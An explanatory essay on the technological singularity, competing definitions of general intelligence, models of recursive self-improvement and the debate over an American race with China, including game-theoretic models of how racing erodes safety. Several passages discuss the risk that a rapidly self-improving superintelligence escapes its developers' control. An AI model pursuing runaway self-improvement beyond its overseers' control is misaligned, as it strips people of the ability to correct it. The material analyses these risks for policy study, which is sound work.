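# The AI singularity and the claim that the United States is racing China to general intelligence

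## What is the singularity, and is it the same as general intelligence?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes further change too rapid or too alien to predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and for decades it was discussed mostly by futurists. In current debate, the word often refers to a more modest idea, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks. American officials, executives and commentators commonly describe the United States as racing China to general intelligence, and some of them call the goal of that race the singularity.

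General intelligence and the singularity are different possible endpoints for an AI race. General intelligence is a level of ability. The singularity, in its most discussed sense, is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. The supposed result is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Whether general intelligence would lead to superintelligence quickly, slowly or not at all is an open question, and much of the urgency in talk of a race depends on the answer.

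### How the word got its meanings

Histories of the singularity usually begin with *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, past which human affairs could not continue as before. The sentence doesn't mention machines, and it follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Drawing on earlier histories, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that in the 1940s von Neumann considered and rejected the idea of runaway AI, which is what "singularity" now means.

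The idea of how a singularity would happen came from other writers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually take control. The British statistician I. J. Good had a version by 1959 and stated it in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

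Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this mechanism in a 1983 opinion article and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The paper lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and improvement of the human brain. Vinge was most interested in the effect on foresight, and described the singularity as a point where existing models of the world fail and must be discarded, much as an animal could not have predicted what humans would do. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also gave an early version of the race argument, though he did not name a country. He wrote that the economic and military advantage of automation is so great that a law against superhuman machines only ensures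 that somebody else gets them first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His version emphasizes exponential progress across many technologies more than machines designing their successors, and it ends with human and machine intelligence merging. He treats human-level AI and the singularity as separate events, expecting the first by 2029 and the second in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

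In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word. People use it loosely for any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers took the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion through recursive improvement, whether or not it reaches infinity.

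For the question of a race, it helps to keep three meanings apart:

- **A threshold of generality.** A machine can do the whole range of human intellectual work. This is AGI, and a test could in principle settle whether someone has built it.
- **Self-accelerating improvement.** Machine intelligence raises its own rate of growth. This is a fact about a trend, and nobody can read it off a single system on a single day.
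- **A limit to prediction.** Events pass beyond what present observers can foresee. This is partly a fact about the observers.

One country could reach the first before another does. It could also enter the second earlier, though it might not notice for some time. The third, the singularity in Vinge's sense, is an odd goal for a race because it rules out forecasting what happens afterward, including whether the first country past it will dominate the world.

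### Good's argument and where it can fail

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. AGI usually means a machine that merely equals people, which does not meet Good's definition. Applying his argument to AGI therefore requires a further step to show that a machine equal to people would lead to one that far surpasses them.

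Chalmers supplied the missing step by splitting the argument into three premises:

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. *Extension:* once there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. *Amplification:* once there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which he puts as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

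"Soon" here means within decades, which is cautious by the field's standards. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". By a defeater, Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. The argument is therefore compatible with a government restricting AI development.

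Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineering should produce it faster. A critic can reply that the brain depends on processes no machine can copy, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. AGI corresponds roughly to the equivalence premise alone, and someone can accept that premise without accepting the rest of the argument for a singularity.

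The extension premise depends on whether the method used to create the AI is what Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning probably are. Ordinary human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in any obvious way. Nor is brain emulation by itself, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

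Most of the dispute concerns the amplification premise. If each system designs the next, the sequence will reach superintelligence only if every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and acknowledges that it could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, it may correlate poorly with skill in design, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation is followed by 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent. Gains that keep halving never add up to more than about 21 per cent over the starting level, while gains that stay at 10 per cent pass a hundred times the starting level by the forty-ninth generation. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good said it would, but only the constant gains produce an explosion.

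As a reason to expect the gains to hold up, Chalmers suggests that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the computer. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers this weak evidence because it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

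Thorstad's own case rests on how research has gone in other fields. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and only enormous increases in money and staff kept chips improving on schedule. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Factories and power stations take time to build. Exponential growth in computing power has also tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction.

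The last of these objections is the most dated. Thorstad wrote that advocates had supplied no plausible measure of ability showing steady exponential increase. The research organisation METR has since published one, the length of task that an AI system can complete, although the length of a software task is hardly the same thing as intelligence. The argument from diminishing returns is stronger, because the problems would get harder for artificial researchers too. But it does not settle the matter alone, because better researchers speed progress up while harder problems slow it down, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

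### What the growth model shows

A one-line equation makes the dispute precise. Let *I* stand for the level of machine intelligence, supposing that a single number can measure it, and let its rate of growth be

dI/dt = k · I^p

The constant *k* sets the general pace of research. The exponent *p* measures feedback, that is, how strongly the present level of intelligence raises the speed of further improvement. When *p* is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. Above 1, the percentage rate itself rises, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Take *I* = 1 at the start and *k* = 0.5 a year:

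| Feedback *p* | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 1.5 years | *I* after 2 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.25 | about 122 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 | about 14 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | infinite | just under 2 years |

The equation doesn't specify which value of *I* is human-level, and choosing *I* = 1 or *I* = 2 doesn't change the curves. General intelligence is a value of *I*, but an explosion depends on *p*, so a machine could match people at everything while its growth still follows the top row of the table.

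General intelligence still matters to growth. Machines that can do research are cheap to copy, and a large population of them would raise *k*. Doubling *k* while *p* stays at 0.5 raises the two-year figure from 2.25 to 4, a large gain but not an explosion. Machines that take over research from people may also raise *p*, because their own ability then contributes directly to the next round of research. People who expect an explosion are relying on this second effect.

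Conversely, an intelligence explosion does not strictly require general intelligence as a first step. Chalmers observed that a system well below human level could start one if it happened to be good at improving itself.

Most advocates have the bottom row in mind, or something near it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad warns about such curves with an example from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population, which had followed that shape for a long time, and the curve went to infinity in 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion. A quantity can grow with *p* above 1 for decades before *p* falls to 1 or below.

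The cases are also hard to tell apart early on. With the same *k*, the curve for a *p* of 1.1 goes to infinity in year 20, while the curve for a *p* of 0.9 never does. But after two years they have reached 2.87 and 2.59, and measurements of machine intelligence are so rough that those values are practically indistinguishable.

Economists have begun to break the single exponent, *p*, into parts that somebody might be able to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats *p* as the sum of two feedback loops. The strength of each loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. One loop runs from the existing stock of algorithms to the discovery of new ones. In most industries the strength of this kind of loop is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. In the other,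 called the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The core loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If the two loops add up to more than 1, with human labour and computing power held fixed, the result is "self-sustaining acceleration".

Suppose, for illustration, that the first loop contributes 0.5, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually fizzles out. If the same rise in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2 per cent instead, the total becomes 1.1 and progress feeds itself, without any machine having to cross a threshold of generality.

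The paper disputes Good's "unquestionably". Even AI that can do all AI research as well as people, at the same cost, does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent it. Acceleration that has already begun may also stop. Suppose AI is good at improving one component, such as the efficiency of the code that runs on the chips, and poor at improving another. The first component soon costs almost nothing, the second accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and the acceleration ends.

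They also separate narrow capability, which helps AI research, from broad capability, which matters to the wider economy. A computer can often check whether a change to an AI system worked, so systems might improve very quickly at building AI and much more slowly at medicine, management or law. That would be an intelligence explosion without general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with accounts in which the two arrive together.

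### What would count as general intelligence

If the race is to AGI, the finish line depends on how AGI is defined. Four definitions are common in discussions of the race, and they conflict.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system can meet this definition even if it fails at tasks nobody pays for. The charter leaves open whether "most" work includes physical labor, which is a large share of all work.

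In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. They grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, excluding physical tasks. A "competent" general system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the ninetieth percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The lowest level of AGI, "emerging", only has to match an unskilled person, and the researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 there. On this scale, the lowest level of AGI had already been reached by 2023, so any continuing race is to a higher level, such as "competent".

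*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally and adds the results into a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 a little under 60, with the largest shortfall in long-term memory. The test is demanding in an unusual way, because excellence in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of long-term memory.

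The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined general intelligence in its 2024 report, where it also proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme. It described systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes general intelligence, and the second describes superintelligence, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The definition therefore rests on an unstated assumption that one leads to the other, a step Chalmers needed two further premises to make.

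Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Suppose a system does most desk work better than the people employed to do it, but retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It might well be AGI under OpenAI's definition, if desk work makes up most of the valuable work. It would probably rank as competent on DeepMind's scale, perhaps expert. It would fail the standard set by Hendrycks and his co-authors because it lacks memory, and it would fall far short of the Commission's. Two governments using different definitions could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the release of such a system had ended the race.

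Grba attributes this variety of definitions to the lack of a settled understanding of intelligence. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke argues that American strategy has fixed on a target it can neither define nor measure, and he quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term". Krikke's claim goes somewhat too far, because the definitions by DeepMind and by Hendrycks and his co-authors each give researchers something to measure, though nobody has agreed on which one to use. None of the four definitions requires a system to improve itself, let alone at an accelerating rate.

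### Where things stood in late 2026

There is no agreed definition of general intelligence, so there is no agreed answer to how close it is. But researchers can try to measure the threshold for acceleration. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the core loop, in which better AI makes AI research more productive. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. They calculate that for progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, about three-fifths of the required minimum.

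The estimate is uncertain because engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence and no company publishes how much computing power it spends on having AI do research. The authors call the calibration tentative, and because the return has been rising, they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In an accompanying note for METR (2026), two of them review the possible bottlenecks, from data to computing power, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

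Recent progress has undisputedly been fast, but rapid growth in inputs can produce spectacular results even with *p* well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled annually in recent years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains the same result in another form. Its model has a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, the gain from each improvement outweighs the difficulty it adds. Rapid progress can occur with the number below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, so observers can misjudge in either direction whether it has passed 1.

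In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. This result is compatible with the estimate of 9 per cent from Cunningham and colleagues, which describes how strong the feedback is now rather than after full automation. The two papers share an author and much of their theory, so they are closer to one body of work than to two independent findings. Together they suggest that an explosion is possible if software research is automated.

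### A policy memo that merges the terms

Writing for policymakers tends to skip these distinctions. One example is *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (Sexton, 2025), a short, clear memo for the Washington think tank Third Way. Sexton first defines the singularity as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself better than people can. He then defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and writes that it will quickly lead to superintelligence because a machine as smart as any human will know how to improve itself at least as well as humans do. A few lines later, he describes the singularity as the threshold at which superintelligence emerges. He also calls it the event horizon of a black hole, though in physics the singularity lies inside the event horizon.

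The word "quickly" relies on both the extension and amplification premises, and the memo doesn't argue for the proportionality thesis. An AI that knew how to improve machines as well as human researchers do would, at first, improve them at the researchers' pace. Elsewhere, Sexton acknowledges that experts do not agree on what qualifies as AGI and may never agree, but his recommendations assume that the singularity is under way or imminent.

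Sexton's memo cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who considered OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, to be AGI already. Nearly a year and a half later, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. So either o3 was not AGI, or AGI does not lead quickly to an explosion, as the memo suggests it does, or "quickly" means a good deal longer than a reader of the memo would suppose.

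Sexton brings in China at the same point, writing that building superintelligence is risky but letting China build it first is riskier. A reader who has followed the merged definitions will take this as a statement about AGI, and perhaps about the next large language model. A lead of a few months could matter enormously if today's systems lead within months to something that surpasses every human mind, but if they lead to the upper rows of the table, coming second would harm a country about as much as coming second with any other important technology.

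## Why would it matter which country gets there first?

The case for racing to general intelligence is that the first country to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. That would make it an exception among new technologies, since countries usually survive coming second. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The advantage has to suffice for "complete world domination", so a head start in exports or a better air force would not qualify.

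The clearest reconstruction of the argument comes from two of its critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. By their definition, a country races when its decisions about frontier AI are mainly attempts to reach AGI before anyone else. With one adjustment, their version has four premises:

1. Somebody can build general intelligence soon.
2. Once it exists, AI improves suddenly, so a short lead in time becomes a wide gap in ability.
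3. A wide gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A rival is also trying to get there, or soon will be.

The adjustment is the second premise, which they treat as a supporting argument. They also say explicitly that a country's security depends on who holds the advantage, which is only implicit in the list. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use the advantage to dominate the world permanently, though any rival with that much power would be a threat.

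Without the first premise, a government might still want AGI eventually, but it would have no reason to accept large risks this year. Without the second, reaching AGI first does not settle who will be ahead later. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if capability rises gradually, other states can develop their own systems and keep rough parity, and a state that sees a rival heading for dominance has time to interfere.

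Without the third premise, the competition continues but has no end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition and a country that falls behind can catch up. The claim that coming second would be intolerable then fails, and so does the case for doing almost anything to avoid it. Without the fourth premise, a country can take its time even if the other three are true.

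The second premise also explains why the race is to AGI. In the racing argument, AGI matters because it is the last step before superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman focus their analysis on superintelligence because a state could benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it had led the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. According to a *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to follow AGI by about a year.

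### What a six-month lead is worth

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that it matters much which country reaches AGI first. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, written in late 2025, he asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, given that models improve gradually. At the time, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, put China perhaps three to six months behind the United States. Froman asks what could happen in six months that would put the first country in a categorically different position from the second.

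The conflicting definitions of AGI support his first doubt. The answer to his second question depends on the feedback *p* in the growth equation dI/dt = k · I^p. Suppose the second country follows the same curve as the first, six months behind, with *k* again at 0.5 a year. If *p* is 0.5, the leader is 1.23 times as capable as the follower after one year and 1.19 times after 1.9 years, so the lead slowly shrinks. If *p* is 1, the ratio stays at 1.28. If *p* is 2, the leader is 1.5 times as capable after one year and six times after 1.9 years, and the ratio then grows without limit.

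A six-month lead therefore matters little unless *p* is above 1, which restates the second premise. Froman describes AGI as "self-improving", and that property might make six months matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for that.

Even a wide gap might not be decisive. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Wang argues that unless the advantage is decisive at once, the United States may lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered enormously who had the bomb first in the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth seems to have mattered much less in the Cold War. He thinks the value of being first depends partly on whether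 the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may require something like a level-30 system against a level-15 one, with no single step making the difference. They give several reasons why such a wide gap would be hard to create. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model. A follower can also steal the leader's model weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state spies, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. If theft fails, a follower could still resort to sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre. Military strength also still depends on factories producing large numbers of weapons such as drones.

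Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage over a nuclear-armed country is decisive only if it removes that country's ability to retaliate. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by enabling missile defences to stop every incoming missile. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence.

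Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of this refutes the third premise. AI may help companies guard their secrets as well as help spies steal them. But a decisive advantage would require AI to improve very fast, the leader to keep its lead, and software to overcome submarines, and much could go wrong along the way.

### The case for going first

A supporter of racing can reply that even a small chance of permanent subjection is enough to justify racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the American government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build, despite the risk of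 human extinction. It will hold back only if the 20 per cent chance falls below 10.

Aschenbrenner's reply makes safety a reason to race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that only a "healthy lead" gives the democracies a margin for error in the volatile period around its arrival. The leader can use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. A country with a lead of two weeks rather than two years probably can't stop to check a worrying system. Aschenbrenner also thinks only American leadership offers a realistic path to an international agreement against the spread of superintelligence.

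Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In a later paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models. It says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that the task now is largely to avoid squandering that lead.

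Supporters of racing can add that alignment research needs advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow the research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They also observe that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a system fails one.

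### A model of leads and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the connection between leads and safety as a simple game. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

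Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what undercutting is worth. If it concedes instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the trailing team. The trailing team is indifferent between the two when

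s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose is *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If the leader is any more careful, a rival gains by undercutting it, and the leader loses the race.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
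| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, undercutting and conceding are worth the same to the trailing team. Undercutting would leave it with a safety level of 0.2, worth 0.2, and conceding is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

Because the score subtracts safety from capability, the two share a scale, and a lead of 0.2 means that the trailing team would have to give up a fifth of the range of safety to catch up. It does not mean that the leader is 20 per cent more capable, and Sacks's three to six months cannot be converted into *D*. Each team's capability in the model is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, which represents how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Leads tend to be wide when µ is large, so skimping on safety gains little. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to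 abandon precautions.

Averaged over all possible leads, with µ and *e* both at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, and five teams face 83 per cent. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance for two teams falls to 50 per cent. Information raises the risk in the model because a team that is close behind can work out exactly how much safety it must sacrifice to win. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect information to help.

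The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since a larger lead makes the leader safer. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. If the United States widened its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by denying China chips, and this raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. The model also takes capability as given, so a country that gets ahead by skipping precautions lowers its *s* without increasing its underlying lead. And the model assumes the third premise, because the first AI ends the contest.

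### How the premises count against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. If the Chinese government believes that an American project will soon cancel its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if China had not noticed what superintelligence means, but then China would not be racing. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project uses so much electricity and equipment. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race itself, but that would require a close race in which the United States no longer had a healthy lead.

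They identify two further dangers. The first is that an AI able to overwhelm every army and every other AI system would probably have to improve extremely fast, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to work out how to control it. The second is that, if control succeeds, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as that country has over others, which could end the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

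Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, add that the United States might lose the race. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman about the risk of preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and evidence that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as badly.

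They also ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow it without intolerable losses. The United States would also have to want the safety rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. That objection might not apply to the next administration, but a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model always does, because it knows the exact odds of disaster.

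Whether these dangers should change a country's choice depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racer's view with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risks of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because of the doubts about decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

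That is true only in the strict sense. With their final numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that a country that holds back can use deterrence and agreements to keep its rival from racing.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. They assign each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those figures, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. The result depends heavily on how well a lone racer would fare, which is also what much of the dispute over racing is about. If a lone racer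 gets 9 instead of 2, the required chance rises to one in two, and if it gets more than 10, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The critics Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, though they call that condition unrealistic. Both sides' arguments therefore depend heavily on the fourth premise, the premise that evidence about China can test most directly.

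### What "driven by a race" could mean

Whether the argument for racing is sound is a separate question from whether it guides American policy. The claim that a race with China drives American AI development is about causes, and people make three versions of it that vary in strength.

The weakest form of the claim is that Americans use the race to justify what they would do anyway. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would damage American prospects against China. A company that trains its models on copyrighted material has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, so OpenAI's argument is evidence that the race is useful in lobbying, but we can't tell from it whether the race changed anything. Speeches and submissions of this kind are enough to support the claim in its weakest form.

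A stronger version of the claim is that the race changes some decisions, so that without it a particular subsidy would have been smaller or a particular safety law would have passed. Evidence for this has to come from decisions in which fear of China outweighed a competing interest, or from policy changes that followed changes in beliefs about China.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the race is the main cause of American AI development, which would look very different without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing requires this, and they deny that the United States and China met the definition in 2025. Supporting the claim would require showing that ordinary profit-seeking could not account for most of the spending.

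Wanting a general technological lead over China is different from wanting to reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of 2024 that a general lead was still the dominant goal in American politics, so an official who speaks of "winning" on AI may mean market share.

### What a government that believed the argument would do

A government that accepted all four premises would name general intelligence as a goal in laws, budgets or orders that bind its agencies, since departments rarely reorganise in response to a speech alone. It would also concentrate computing power in a crash programme, because dividing scarce chips among competing companies would waste a lead that might decide everything. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's Manhattan Project proposal follows this logic.

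It would also deny its rival chips and accept heavy losses in sales, because permanent subjection would be far worse. Testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Finally, it would guard model weights as closely as weapons designs, because one successful theft could undo the other three measures.

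Each of these actions could have another motive:

| Action | Rival explanation | What would point to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Naming general intelligence as a goal | Industrial policy: an ambitious target attracts money and talent | The document defines the goal, sets a date and makes an agency answerable for it |
| Concentrating computing power | Commerce: companies build data centres to serve paying customers | The state directs the chips to one project that has no customers |
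| Denying chips | Concern about China's military modernisation | The ban covers purely civilian buyers and survives when sales would be lucrative |
| Guarding model weights | Commerce: companies protect trade secrets | Developers accept slower research to keep out foreign spies, and nobody publishes frontier weights |

An action supports the racing explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the rival one. Large data centres are likely under both, so they are weak evidence. Giving up profitable sales is stronger evidence. Deregulation is also weak evidence, because any government that listened to business would avoid slowing its own developers, whether or not it was racing.

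The absence of these actions is also hard to interpret. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a government could leave AGI out of its public documents to conceal a similar project, although the construction and electricity demand would be harder to hide. A government that expected AGI to be twenty years away could also accept every premise but the first and have no reason to begin a crash programme now.

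## How did a race with China enter American AI politics?

Between 2017 and 2022, American officials and executives who spoke of an AI race with China mostly meant a contest for technological leadership, with military and commercial rewards. Few meant a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fear that China might build AGI first spread among White House officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a wider public in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration began to describe victory as market share, with most of the world using American chips and models.

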